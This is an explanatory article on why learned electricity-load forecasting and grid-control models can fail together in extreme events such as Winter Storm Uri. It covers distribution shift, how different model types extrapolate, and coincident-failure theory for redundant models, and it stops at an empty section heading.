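# Learned forecasting and control models failing together in extreme events

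## What the forecasts are used for and what failing together means

Grid operators, retailers, delivery firms and navigation services base many routine decisions on forecasts from learned models. These models are fitted to past data, such as last winter's electricity use, last month's sales or the speed of cars on a road at five on a Friday. They range from simple regressions to large neural networks. A control model then turns the forecast, or a live measurement, into an action such as ordering stock, choosing a delivery route or starting a power plant. Most control models are fixed rules or optimisation programs, but a few are learned.

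Past data come mostly from ordinary periods, so an extreme event, such as the lockdowns of 2020, Winter Storm Uri in February 2021 or Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, can make many of these models wrong at once. Firms and grid operators plan for a single wrong forecast. Many forecasts that are wrong in the same direction may be harder to absorb, because an operator often covers its mistake with a neighbour's surplus, and the neighbour may have none if it made the same mistake. This does not establish how much of the damage in such events came from learned models. Popular accounts tend to mix the models' errors with bad planning assumptions, software faults and frozen equipment.

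### From a forecast to an action

Load is the electricity that customers draw at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). Grids store little electricity, so a grid operator (called a balancing authority in US reports) has to keep supply and load equal in its area from second to second. Large steam plants can take many hours to start, so the operator relies on the day-ahead forecast to decide a day in advance which plants to have running. This step is called unit commitment.

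*Massively Digitized Power Grid* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps after day-ahead scheduling. Every 5 to 10 minutes, a second program, economic dispatch, sets the output of each running plant using a forecast for the minutes ahead. Automatic signals sent to the generators every 2 to 4 seconds correct the remaining imbalance between supply and demand. These later steps can correct a bad day-ahead forecast only with plants that are already running or can start quickly, so errors made the day before matter most.

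PJM (2023), the grid operator for all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, D.C., also uses its load forecast to decide whether owners may take plants and lines out of service for repair. Its day-ahead market uses the load that buyers bid for instead of this forecast, but the forecast can still affect those bids. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2022) points out that bidders also use day-ahead load forecasts, and PJM's *Load Forecasting Supports Reliability and Efficiency* (2024) reports that they often use PJM's own to plan their bids.

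Forecast error is the forecast minus the actual load, as a percentage of the actual load. A forecast of 97,000 MW against an actual load of 100,000 MW has an error of −3%, and the minus sign marks an under-forecast. PJM aims to keep the error within 3% in either direction. The goal in New England is 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% in summer, according to *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* (Zheng, 2025), a talk by the chief technologist of ISO New England (ISO-NE), the region's grid operator.

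Errors in both directions cost money. *Analysis of the value for unit commitment of improved load forecasts* (Hobbs, Jitprapaikulsarn and colleagues, 1999) found that under-forecasts lead to purchases of expensive last-minute power and over-forecasts to the cost of starting too many plants. In an extreme event, an under-forecast can do much more harm than an over-forecast, because last-minute power may not be for sale at any price. An operator that cannot find it has to shed load, which means deliberately cutting off customers to keep the grid from collapsing.

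The seasonal peak forecast gives the highest load that planners expect in a coming season. They use it to judge whether the region has enough power plants. If it is too low, the region can run short of power even when the day-ahead forecast is perfect.

A supermarket's reordering system is simpler. A learned model predicts sales of each item, and a rule adds a safety stock, subtracts the stock on hand or on order, and orders the difference. Suppose the model predicts sales of 40 packs of rice a day, the next delivery is three days away and the safety stock is 30 packs. The target is then 150 packs, so with 60 on the shelf and none on order, the rule orders 90. If customers start buying 120 packs a day, the 60 on the shelf last half a day and the 90 ordered sell out within a day of arriving. Planners usually set the safety stock from past forecast errors, so a period of steady sales leads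 to a small safety stock as well as a low forecast.

Navigation services predict a travel time for every stretch of road, and a search program finds the route with the smallest total. If the predicted time is 22 minutes by motorway and 27 by back roads, the service recommends the motorway. These recommendations affect the travel times being predicted, because sending enough drivers down one road will slow it. The service can detect the slowdown from phone data within minutes, whereas a shop may wait days for its next delivery and a cold power plant may need most of a day to start.

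### Reserves, and why neighbours share them

Reserve is spare capacity that an operator holds, or borrows from neighbours, to cover forecast errors and breakdowns. Holding it is expensive because plants that may earn little must stand ready. Neighbouring grids seldom need reserve in the same hour, so they share it and each can hold less.

The saving depends on how far their errors move together. Take *n* areas of equal size whose forecast errors each have a standard deviation of σ (a measure of the typical miss), with a correlation of ρ between any two areas. The standard deviation of their combined error is

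σ × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ).

If four areas share reserve and each has a forecast error with a standard deviation (σ) of 500 MW, the standard deviation of their combined error depends on the correlation (ρ) between the errors. It is 1,000 MW when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), because an over-forecast in one area offsets an under-forecast in another. It rises to about 1,580 MW at ρ = 0.5 and 2,000 MW at ρ = 1, which is the same as the total without sharing. A group that sized its reserve on ordinary days, when ρ is low, would hold too little for a day when ρ is high. The same calculation applies to plant breakdowns, so a cold spell that stops plants in every area uses up the shared reserve even where the load forecasts are good.

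### The models in use

Researchers were using neural networks to forecast electrical load by 1991, the date of a journal paper cited in the literature review *Electrical peak demand forecasting* (2021). In *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks*, McMenamin and Monforte (1998) wrote that utilities were beginning to use them for day-ahead forecasts. They explained that such a network is a flexible nonlinear equation, which a statistician can fit by least squares like any other. ISO-NE has used neural networks for more than 20 years, and Zheng calls load forecasting the most successful use of machine learning in grid operations.

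Older and simpler methods are still used alongside them. *Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem* (2019) found that the most common techniques in the studies it reviewed were linear regression, neural networks, gradient boosting, and ARIMA, which extends a series from its own recent values and errors. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. An undated notice from NYISO, New York's grid operator, describes neural networks combined with ordinary regression for each of eleven zones. The models use weather data from a single vendor and are refitted every year before June. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes a tool that forecasts the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers by averaging seven models, most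 of them built from trees.

People still adjust the forecasts by hand. PJM's dispatchers change the forecast throughout a shift, and one of their tools finds past days that resemble the coming one. In PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, a PJM meteorologist explains that this tool often outperforms the neural networks on holidays. Under ISO-NE's written procedure, *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), a human forecaster has the final say each morning and decides how much weight each model gets. Some of the region's neural networks emphasize the last two days of data, and others weight the recent past evenly. The procedure calls for a lower weight where a model diverges from the rest. That is sensible on most days, but when most of the models share an error, it could reduce the weight of the one that is right. The procedure also lowers the weight of models that respond badly to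 changing weather, which might offset that reduction.

Learned controllers, which choose the action themselves, are much rarer. Most of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect the most reward. Xie and colleagues compiled a table of studies on grid monitoring and control. Two of its three reinforcement-learning entries ran on standard test networks, and the third concerned energy use in buildings. ERCOT lists the method only among possible future uses. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) found deployments in some low-risk, local systems but none on a large scale. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) still calls real-world deployment limited. One reason it gives is that standard methods maximise the average reward and offer no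 hard guarantee against a catastrophic action in a rare disturbance.

One trial suggests that learned controllers face more ordinary problems on real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compared a learned controller with a rule-based one over 90 days in simulation and then three days on the real system. The learned controller performed worse on the real system than in simulation. It left one of the generating units idle throughout and did not take advantage of changing power prices, partly because its designers had given it no forecasts.

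On a grid, a learned forecast usually feeds a conventional optimiser while a person watches. If the forecast is too low, the optimiser can work correctly and still return the cheapest schedule for a load that will not occur.

### Common cause, cascade and coincidence

Coincident error means large errors by several operators' models in the same period. It is an observation, and it leaves the cause open.

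One possible cause is common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent units fail for the same reason, like two back-up power supplies plugged into one socket. Another is a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. For example, a transmission line trips, its current shifts to a second line, and the second line overloads and trips too. The failures may also be unrelated, with several operators having problems at the same time by chance.

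A hypothetical example shows why chance is usually a poor explanation for joint errors. If three operators each have a large error on one day in 100, independently, all three will have one on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. If an event that occurs on one day in 1,000 also causes large errors for all three, joint errors become roughly a thousand times more frequent. Each operator's own rate of bad days rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, a change it would hardly notice by studying its own record alone.

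An analyst can distinguish a cascade from a common-mode failure by asking whether preventing the first failure would have prevented the rest. It would in a cascade, but in a common-mode failure, an operator that repairs its own model helps itself and leaves its neighbours' models as wrong as before. Real events can combine the two, for instance when one cold front pushes load above every forecast in a region and the first area to run short then causes the next to run short.

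Algorithmic monoculture, the reliance of many decision-makers on the same model or component, can cause common-mode failure. Models built by separate teams can also fail together, because they may have been trained on data from mostly the same winters.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that learned models fail together in extreme events, and that this makes the services that rely on them fail together too, depends on five claims. If only the first three are true, the models err at the same time, but somebody catches the errors or a reserve absorbs them. A grid can also shed load even when all five are false, if enough of its power plants freeze.

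1. **The operators fitted their models to similar ordinary periods.** Training records that include comparable extremes would count against this, as would separate models for extreme conditions that had proved themselves in one. PJM marks some of its models as suited to extreme temperatures, and ERCOT's tool has an extra neural network for some extreme weather, but a label of this kind is a statement of purpose and the test is how the model does on the day. On the other side, the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, told S&P Global after Elliott that it had lacked adequate historical data on extreme wind chill.

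2. **One event takes all the models outside those periods.** The general name for a gap between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is distribution shift. In an input shift the inputs leave their usual range, as in record cold. In a relation shift the same inputs lead to a different outcome, as in a lockdown, when an ordinary Tuesday with ordinary weather no longer brings an ordinary Tuesday's load. The premise fails if the event reaches the operators at different times, or if the models were sound and the weather forecast was wrong. The second possibility is a serious one. At the hot end of PJM's range, one degree Fahrenheit goes with about 2,600 MW of load, so a temperature forecast three degrees too low could hide nearly 8,000 MW from a model with nothing wrong with it.

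3. **Their errors then point the same way.** If one operator under-forecasts while its neighbour over-forecasts, the neighbour has started plants it does not need and can sell the surplus. Evidence on this premise has to keep the sign of each error and the hour it occurred. An average of error sizes, however large, cannot settle it.

4. **Operators act before anyone corrects the error.** ISO-NE's procedure requires a new forecast when actual load departs from the old one by more than 400 MW and the gap looks likely to last, and PJM refreshes its hourly forecast every hour. If corrections like these arrive in time to start more plants, the premise is false. The 400 MW rule responds to a gap that has already opened, which may be too late for a slow plant (a large change in the weather forecast can prompt an earlier update). The premise looks weakest for navigation, where a new route takes seconds.

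5. **Each operator's back-up depends on the others being right.** This one fails where the back-up is the operator's own: plants it has kept in reserve with fuel on site, or a retailer's full warehouse. It also fails where neighbours made the same error and still had power to spare, and where the lines between two areas were already full, because then a better forecast next door would have delivered nothing more.

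## Why a model fitted to ordinary periods errs in an extreme one

A load-forecasting model takes a set of inputs *x*, such as tomorrow's temperature, the hour and the day of the week, and returns an estimate of the load *y*. Its past data come from a joint distribution with two parts:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

P(*x*) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs. P(*y* | *x*) describes the distribution of loads for a given combination, such as 8 a.m. on a Tuesday at 3 °C. An extreme event can change either distribution, and the two kinds of change have different remedies.

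### Input shift and relation shift

An input shift, such as record cold, changes P(*x*) but not P(*y* | *x*). A relation shift, such as a lockdown, does the reverse. Machine-learning researchers call these covariate shift and concept shift, the terms used in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026). According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025), research on concept shift in time series remains limited.

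An operator can spot an input shift in advance, because the weather forecast shows a temperature colder than any in the record. A model that extrapolates well may still produce a good forecast. A relation shift does not show in the inputs, so the operator can detect it only from the actual load, after the forecast has failed. Better extrapolation cannot help, because every input is within its usual range.

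Whether a change counts as a relation shift depends on which inputs the modeller chose. Let *z* be the share of offices that are open. Then

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) × P(*z* | *x*), summed over the values of *z*.

A lockdown changes P(*z* | *x*), where *x* is the model's inputs, such as the day of the week, and *z* is the share of offices open. If the modeller adds *z* as an input, the shift in the relation between inputs and outcome becomes a shift in the inputs, which anyone can detect before the forecast is made. The outcome may be no easier to forecast, though, because the record probably contains no non-holiday Tuesday with most offices closed.

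*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that a change in P(*y* | *x*) is not well defined where the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. If no past day reached −15 °C, there is no old relation at that temperature to compare with the new one. Calling record cold a pure input shift therefore requires an assumption about how heating behaves at temperatures the data do not cover.

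### Why load climbs faster as it gets colder

A building loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. If every heater turned electricity into heat at a fixed rate, load would rise in a straight line as the temperature fell. But Skiles, Rhodes and Webber (2024) explain in *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* that a heat pump delivers less heat per unit of electricity as it gets colder outside. When the pump cannot keep up, a resistance heater switches on, which delivers only one unit of heat per unit of electricity. Below a threshold such as −17.8 °C, most heat pumps shut off and the resistance heater supplies all the heat.

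One study simulated about 5,000 representative Texas homes in the weather of February 2021, scaled the results up to the whole ERCOT area and added an estimate for commercial buildings. Heating made up as much as 72% of demand during Winter Storm Uri. In a scenario where every building had an ordinary heat pump, total demand more than doubled in 38 hours as the average temperature fell from 1.2 °C to −12.0 °C. At around −5 °C, demand in that scenario rose above demand with the existing mix of heaters. Data that stop at −5 °C would therefore miss much of the steep rise in demand.

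### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *c* be the number of degrees below freezing, and suppose the true load in MW is

50,000 + 600*c* + 40*c*².

The load is 50,000 MW at 0 °C, 54,000 MW at −5 °C and 68,000 MW at −15 °C. The training data contain one reading for each whole degree from 0 °C to −5 °C, and the operator needs a forecast for −15 °C. All the models receive a perfect temperature forecast.

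A straight-line regression fitted by least squares gives 49,867 + 800*c*. Its largest error on the training data is 133 MW, or 0.3%, so checking it against past days would reveal little wrong. At −15 °C it predicts 61,867 MW.

In a boosted-tree model, by contrast, each tree splits the temperature range into intervals and assigns one constant to each. Everything colder than the last split falls into the same interval, so the model forecasts 54,000 MW at both −5 °C and −15 °C. *Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason boosted trees, which are very popular among load forecasters, fail in extreme weather.

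A ReLU neural network combines units that output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. The result is a curve made of a finite number of straight pieces, so it must eventually become a single straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of a simplified two-layer network converge quickly to a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with networks of various sizes, this happened almost immediately outside the training data, and the networks failed to continue a quadratic curve. If the network in the example continues at 960 MW per degree, its slope over the last degree, it predicts 63,600 MW.

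| Model | Behaviour below −5 °C | Forecast at −15 °C | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line regression | Rises 800 MW per degree | 61,867 MW | −9.0% |
| Boosted trees | Stays at the −5 °C value | 54,000 MW | −20.6% |
| ReLU neural network | Rises 960 MW per degree | 63,600 MW | −6.5% |

All three under-forecast because they don't capture the upward bend in the true curve. The regression would under-forecast by more if its training data included milder days, because those days would flatten its line.

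Other types of model can do worse. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a network built from S-shaped tanh units levels off to a constant outside its data. If it levelled off right at the edge of the data, its forecast would match the trees', so a choice of unit that hardly matters on ordinary days could make a difference of 9,600 MW here. In the examples in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020), support vector regression fits its data well but drifts back towards their average outside their range. The average load in this training set is 51,867 MW, so a forecast that fell all the way back to it would have an error of about −24% at −15 °C.

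A modeller who suspected that the relationship was curved could fit a quadratic instead. It would predict the 68,000 MW load at −15 °C exactly, but only because the invented curve is a quadratic. Real load has to level off somewhere. Yang, Ren and colleagues explain that above about 41 °C nearly every air conditioner is already running, so further warming adds less load. The same should happen in deep cold once every heater is running at full power and the houses just get colder. If load levelled off in this way and reached only 62,000 MW at −15 °C, the quadratic would over-forecast by 9.7% and the straight line would be almost right. A modeller whose data stopped at −5 °C could not tell from them which curve was correct.

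Yang, Ren and colleagues try to address this problem by letting engineers build what they know into the model. The model adds up one curve per input, and an expert can require a curve to rise, or to bend upwards, over a chosen range. In a test on unprecedented heat, two standard additive models predicted flat or falling load, while the constrained model's predictions kept rising. This is a sensible way to handle an input shift, but it constrains the direction of the change in load more firmly than the amount, because the experts they consulted could usually describe the shape of the curve but not the exact change.

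More data from ordinary periods may not help. Xu and colleagues found that a network can correctly extend even a straight-line relation beyond its training data only if those data cover enough combinations of inputs. Errors outside the data were much larger when one input never varied or took only one sign. Similarly, if every very cold day in a record was a working day, the record would leave a gap for very cold holidays.

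### When yesterday's load is an input

Most short-term models also use recent load, because on ordinary days it is one of the best predictors of the next day's load. It can be a poor predictor when the temperature falls fast.

To continue the example, suppose the forecast gives 40% weight to yesterday's load and 60% to the ReLU network's estimate from temperature. On an ordinary day, when the temperature slips from −1 °C to −3 °C, the load rises from 50,640 to 52,160 MW and the forecast is 1.2% too low. If the temperature instead falls from 0 °C to −15 °C overnight, yesterday's 50,000 MW drags the forecast down:

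0.4 × 50,000 + 0.6 × 63,600 = 58,160 MW.

The error is −14.5%, more than twice the network's own error of −6.5%. If the cold lasts a second day, yesterday's load is 68,000 MW and the error shrinks to −3.9%, smaller than it would be with temperature alone. When the temperature returns to 0 °C, the forecast is 14.4% too high. Using yesterday's load as an input therefore makes the forecast worse on days when the weather changes, including the first cold day, when the operator most needs to have started extra plants.

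A lag in the data also handicaps day-ahead forecasts. An operator preparing one in the morning does not yet have that day's full load data, so the latest complete day is two days before the day being forecast.

The model can avoid much of this damage by using yesterday's *error* instead of yesterday's load. The error is the difference between the actual load and the temperature model's forecast for that day. In the example, yesterday's error was zero, so the forecast for the first cold day stays at 63,600 MW. The second day's forecast then rises to 65,360 MW, as before. A flexible network could learn such a rule, but it has little to learn from if the training data contain few sudden drops. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* reports that recurrent networks, which process a series step by step and feed their own forecasts back in, extrapolate reasonably well until the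 recent past stops being a reliable guide to the future.

### What an average error leaves out

Forecasters usually judge a model by its mean absolute percentage error, the average size of its percentage errors regardless of sign. Suppose a model's daily error averages 2% over a year, including a 10% miss on one extreme day, when accuracy matters most. The daily errors add up to 365 × 2 = 730 percentage points, and the extreme day contributes only 10 of them. A perfect forecast for that day would have lowered the yearly average to 720 / 365 = 1.97%, an improvement of less than 0.03 percentage points.

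At a load of 68,000 MW, a 10% error is 6,800 MW. A rival model might have an average error of 2.1% on ordinary days and miss by only 3%, or 2,040 MW, on the extreme one. Its yearly average would still be 2.1%, so it would rank below the first model, even though it would have reduced the operator's shortfall by 4,760 MW.

Squaring the errors before averaging gives large misses more weight, but one extreme day still has little effect on the average. If the 364 ordinary days each have an error of about 1.98%, adding the 10% day raises the root mean square error only to 2.04%. Least-squares fitting minimises the sum of squared errors, so it gains little from sacrificing accuracy on hundreds of mild days to improve one cold day.

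Choosing models by their average performance on ordinary days may favour a type that does worse in extreme events, because that average measures only the fit within the range of the data. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* describes a trade-off in which linear models continue a trend beyond that range but fit curved relations within it less accurately, while common nonlinear models fit those relations more accurately but do not continue the trend.

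Yang, Tuo and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Weather and Time Features in Machine Learning-aided ERCOT Load Forecasting*, used Texan load and weather data from 2011 to 2021 to forecast load up to four hours ahead. The simplest learned model, a support vector machine, had the lowest average error at 1.26%. A plain neural network had an error of 1.68%, and two more elaborate networks fell in between. Repeating the latest hour's load gave an error of 8.1%. The learned models' errors are low, but the study did not score extreme days separately. Support vector models can also drift back to the average outside their data, so this ranking does not show which model would forecast best in a record freeze.

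### Texan load in the freeze of 2021

The February 2021 freeze in Texas fell outside the data used to fit models of the state's electricity load. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) combined estimates of how load depends on temperature with estimates of power plant outages, and applied them to 71 years of weather. Calculating the power shortfall during the freeze required an estimate of how much electricity Texans would have used without the blackouts.

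*Risk of winterization cost explains unpreparedness of Texan power system* reports that the researchers' load record began in 2004 and that the population-weighted temperature had never been so low in that period. They therefore did not know how demand would react to such cold.

Gruber, Gauster and colleagues' load model seemed at first to overestimate the power deficit, and they corrected it with ERCOT's forecasts from the storm. A model used outside the range of its data therefore need not err on the low side, as all three do in the worked example. This was one team's model, so it doesn't show whether separately built models would have erred in the same direction. The revised study, *Profitability and investment risk of Texan power system winterization* (2021), put the peak within 260 MW of ERCOT's forecast. This agreement doesn't independently confirm either figure, because the team had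 adapted the model to ERCOT's forecasts.

Nobody can measure the forecast error at the peak, because the blackouts cut off some of the load that the models were forecasting. ERCOT's later estimate of what the load would have been on 16 February is 76,800 MW. Skiles and colleagues cite another study's estimate of 81,900 MW, and their own simulation gives 88,700 MW, although their method also overestimated the summer peak by more than 7,000 MW. Depending on which estimate is right, a forecast of 77,000 MW could have been almost perfect or 13% too low.

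Blackouts also distort the data used to fit later models. The record for the blackout hours shows the load ERCOT served, which was far below what customers wanted, so a model fitted to the uncorrected record would associate the most severe cold with a fall in load.

Training on a longer record could help by including more extreme freezes, but older load data would introduce a relation shift, because Texans have changed how they heat their homes. Gruber and colleagues ran their model on the weather since 1950 and found eight earlier freezes that would have caused severe shortages on the 2021 grid. The 1989 freeze was colder than the one in 2021, at −14.2 °C compared with −12.0 °C.

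Shaffer, Quintero and Rhodes (2022), in *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*, used hourly data from 2002 to 2020 to estimate how load responds to temperature in each of ERCOT's eight weather zones. In five zones, which account for roughly 90% of load, the response to cold was steeper in the latest years than in the earliest. Over about 15 years, the share of households with electric heating had risen from 52% to 61%. The researchers then extrapolated both responses to the temperatures of February 2021. After allowing for population and general growth, the later response gave a peak about 10,800 MW higher than the earlier one, a difference equal to about 14% of ERCOT's estimate of peak demand.

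This estimate is also an extrapolation. They extended a straight line, fitted to the logarithm of load, beyond the coldest data, and they stress that the link to electric heating is a correlation. Still, the figure suggests that a model fitted to 2002–2006 could have extrapolated its own relation perfectly and still predicted far too little load. During Uri, both the inputs and their relation to load had shifted, and a modeller who used older data to correct for the first shift would have made the error from the second worse.

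### Complex models on the cold and hot days of 2024 and 2025

The most detailed recent test is by Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*. They trained models on ERCOT's hourly load and weather from 2018 to 2022, tuned them on 2023 and tested them on 2024 and 2025, which included an Arctic outbreak, a summer heat dome and a December cold snap. Their main model averages the forecasts of a convolutional network, which suits short local patterns, and a transformer, which can relate distant hours. To score extremes separately, they selected 142 "events" in which load was unusually far from the median for its month.

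| Model | Average error, all test hours | Average error, extreme events |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 2.20% | 4.30% |
| Convolutional network | 1.72% | 3.48% |
| Transformer | 1.28% | 2.61% |
| Average of the last two networks | 1.18% | 2.07% |

In the extremes, errors roughly doubled for the three single networks and rose by three quarters for the combination. The ranking stayed the same, so in this case the model with the best average was also the best on unusual days. An earlier transformer scored 1.30% on extremes, but the events were selected differently, so its figure is not comparable.

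The researchers also tested adding some physics, by penalising forecasts that strayed too far from a fitted curve of load against temperature or jumped by more than about 4,800 MW in an hour. Together the two penalties cut the root mean square error on extreme events by 14.7%, from 1,861 to 1,587 MW. The fitted curve resembles the one in the worked example, giving about 60,200 MW at −5 °C and 85,300 MW at −15 °C. At −15 °C, trees whose forecasts stayed flat below −5 °C would therefore forecast 29% too low, and a network that continued in a straight line from −5 °C would forecast 5.5% too low.

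In these models, lagged load was the most influential input overall, but temperature overtook it in extreme events. The transformer reportedly tended to rely heavily on the previous 24 hours, which the convolutional network partly corrected at the start of cold fronts. Errors in the cold were not all under-forecasts, since without the physics penalties the combined model briefly over-forecast load by about 3,100 MW during the cold snap of 22 December 2024.

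These results are encouraging, but the test is much easier than the problem a grid operator faces. The models forecast only the next hour, while an operator has to decide whether to start slow plants a day ahead. The training data include Winter Storm Uri, so most of the test days were probably rare but no colder than days already on record. The extreme-event comparison also includes no simple model. The study reports its linear regression only in the overall results, where the average error of 11.1% is so high that it was probably a weak baseline.

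More complex models did better on unusual days in this one study, but there is little evidence that complexity alone helps beyond the range of the data. There, ReLU networks should in theory extrapolate in a straight line, however many layers they have. Averaging different models helped, and so did building the shape of the curve into them. A harder test would leave Uri out of the training data, forecast a full day ahead and include a well-built regression with a nonlinear response to cold.

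## Why separately built models can be wrong on the same day

An operator that distrusts its own model in extreme weather can average forecasts from several teams. This works well when the teams' errors are unrelated, but badly when one event pushes all the errors in the same direction, which can happen even if the teams share no code and never speak to each other.

### What averaging removes

The formula for shared reserve gave the standard deviation of the total error of *n* areas. Dividing it by *n* gives the standard deviation of the average error of *n* models:

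σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*).

Suppose five models each have errors with a standard deviation (σ) of 3%. If the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the error of the average forecast has a standard deviation of 1.3%. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 2.7%, so the four extra models have reduced it by less than a tenth. Even a thousand models would leave it at 2.7%, because it cannot fall below σ√ρ.

The standard deviation measures how errors scatter around their mean, so it leaves out any bias that the models share. Averaging forecasts does not reduce that bias. If every model's forecast for a record-cold day is 8% too low, with an independent scatter of 3%, the average of five forecasts will also be about 8% too low. The root mean square error falls only from 8.5% for one model to 8.1% for the average of five.

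The correlation between models' errors over a whole year can be low even if the models fail together on extreme days. Suppose the five models' errors are unrelated on 99% of days and share the 8% bias on the other 1%, the extreme days. The correlation over all days is only 0.07, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.6% for the average forecast's error. On the extreme days, the average forecast misses by about 8%, five times that standard deviation.

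### Days that are hard for every model

Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written programs are unlikely to fail independently, although advocates of the technique had assumed they would.

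Two coins illustrate the argument. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. They actually do so in 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². Neither coin affects the other, but if the first lands tails, the 60% condition is more likely to hold, and so the second is more likely to land tails too.

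To apply this to forecasting, let *x* be a day, and count a forecast as a failure if it is more than 5% below the actual load. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly built model fails on day *x*. One can think of it as the share of failures among all the models that competent teams might have built. If two teams work separately, and their models fail independently on any given day, both fail on day *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all days, this is

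P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so E[θ]² is how often two models would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much θ varies from day to day. It is zero if every day is equally hard and positive otherwise. In practice some days are harder than others, so two models will fail together more often than independence implies. This happens even when the average failure rate is low, because the excess depends on how much θ varies, not on its average.

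Suppose θ is 0.02 on 99% of days and 0.8 on the remaining 1%. These numbers are invented. The average failure rate is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0278,

or about ten days a year. Two models fail together with probability

0.99 × 0.02² + 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0068,

about 9 times the 0.00077 that independence implies. For five models the ratio is about 200,000.

| Models | All fail together, if independent | All fail together, in the example |
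|---|---|---|
| 2 | One day in 1,294 | One day in 147 |
| 3 | One day in 47,000 | One day in 195 |
| 5 | One day in 60 million | One day in 305 |

An operator that assumed the models fail independently would expect all five to fail together once in 165,000 years. In the example, they fail together more than once a year on average. After one model fails, the chance that the day is extreme rises from 1% to 29%, and after two fail, it rises to 94%. The third model then has a 75% chance of failing.

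Using the median forecast is a common safeguard against one bad model. The median of five forecasts is more than 5% too low exactly when at least three of the five are. On ordinary days in the example, the median cuts the failure rate from 2% to less than 0.01%. On extreme days it raises the rate from 80% to 94%, because most of the models are wrong. Over all days, the median of five fails on 0.95% of days, compared with 2.78% for a single model. The median of seven fails slightly more often than the median of five.

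Eckhardt and Lee proved that adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong wherever θ is above one half. They had no measurements of θ, so they assumed its distribution. In the case they considered reasonable for software, θ never rose above 0.1, and a majority vote among five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold, so assuming independence would have greatly overstated the benefit of redundancy.

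### Combining methods that fail on different days

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams draw on the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, replied that a manager can make the teams use different methods. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, each method has its own chance of failure on each day, and

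P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same days are hard for both methods, and negative if the days that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, joint failures are rarer than independence implies.

Suppose method A is the one in the example above, which fails on 2% of ordinary days and 80% of extreme ones. Method B is a cold-weather model that fails on 10% of ordinary days and 5% of extreme ones.

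| Pair of models | Both fail, over all days | Both fail, on extreme days |
|---|---|---|
| Two of method A | One day in 147 | 64% |
| Two of method B | One day in 101 | 0.25% |
| One of each | One day in 420 | 4% |

The models in the mixed pair fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which would give one joint failure in 362 days. Method B alone fails more than three times as often as method A alone, so a planner who ranked models by overall failure rate would discard it.

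One objection to this example is that an operator who knows tomorrow will be record cold can simply use method B. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) makes the more general point that the advice to mix methods rests on averages, and somebody who knows the conditions may do better with two units of the type that suits them. Mixing methods is therefore most useful when nobody can tell in advance what kind of day is coming, as at the start of a relation shift.

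Negative covariance may also be hard to achieve. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) leaves open whether it has any practical use. The paper reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from separately written programs and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but it calls that experiment rather contrived. A weaker result is easier to rely on. If two models of method A are as likely to fail together as two models of method B, then a pair with one model from each is, on average, no more likely to fail together than a pair from either method. The mixed pair is less likely to fail together unless every day is as hard for one method as for the other. This guarantee does not extend to a majority vote among three models, where mixing methods can make failure more likely.

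Forecasting models that use very different methods can still make the same error. In the earlier worked example, the regression, the boosted trees and the neural network all under-forecast at −15 °C, so combining them would have given little protection. Adding a model with an upward-bending curve would have helped more, because its forecast at that temperature was either correct or too high. A team that wants useful variety should therefore compare how its models behave outside the training data.

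### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

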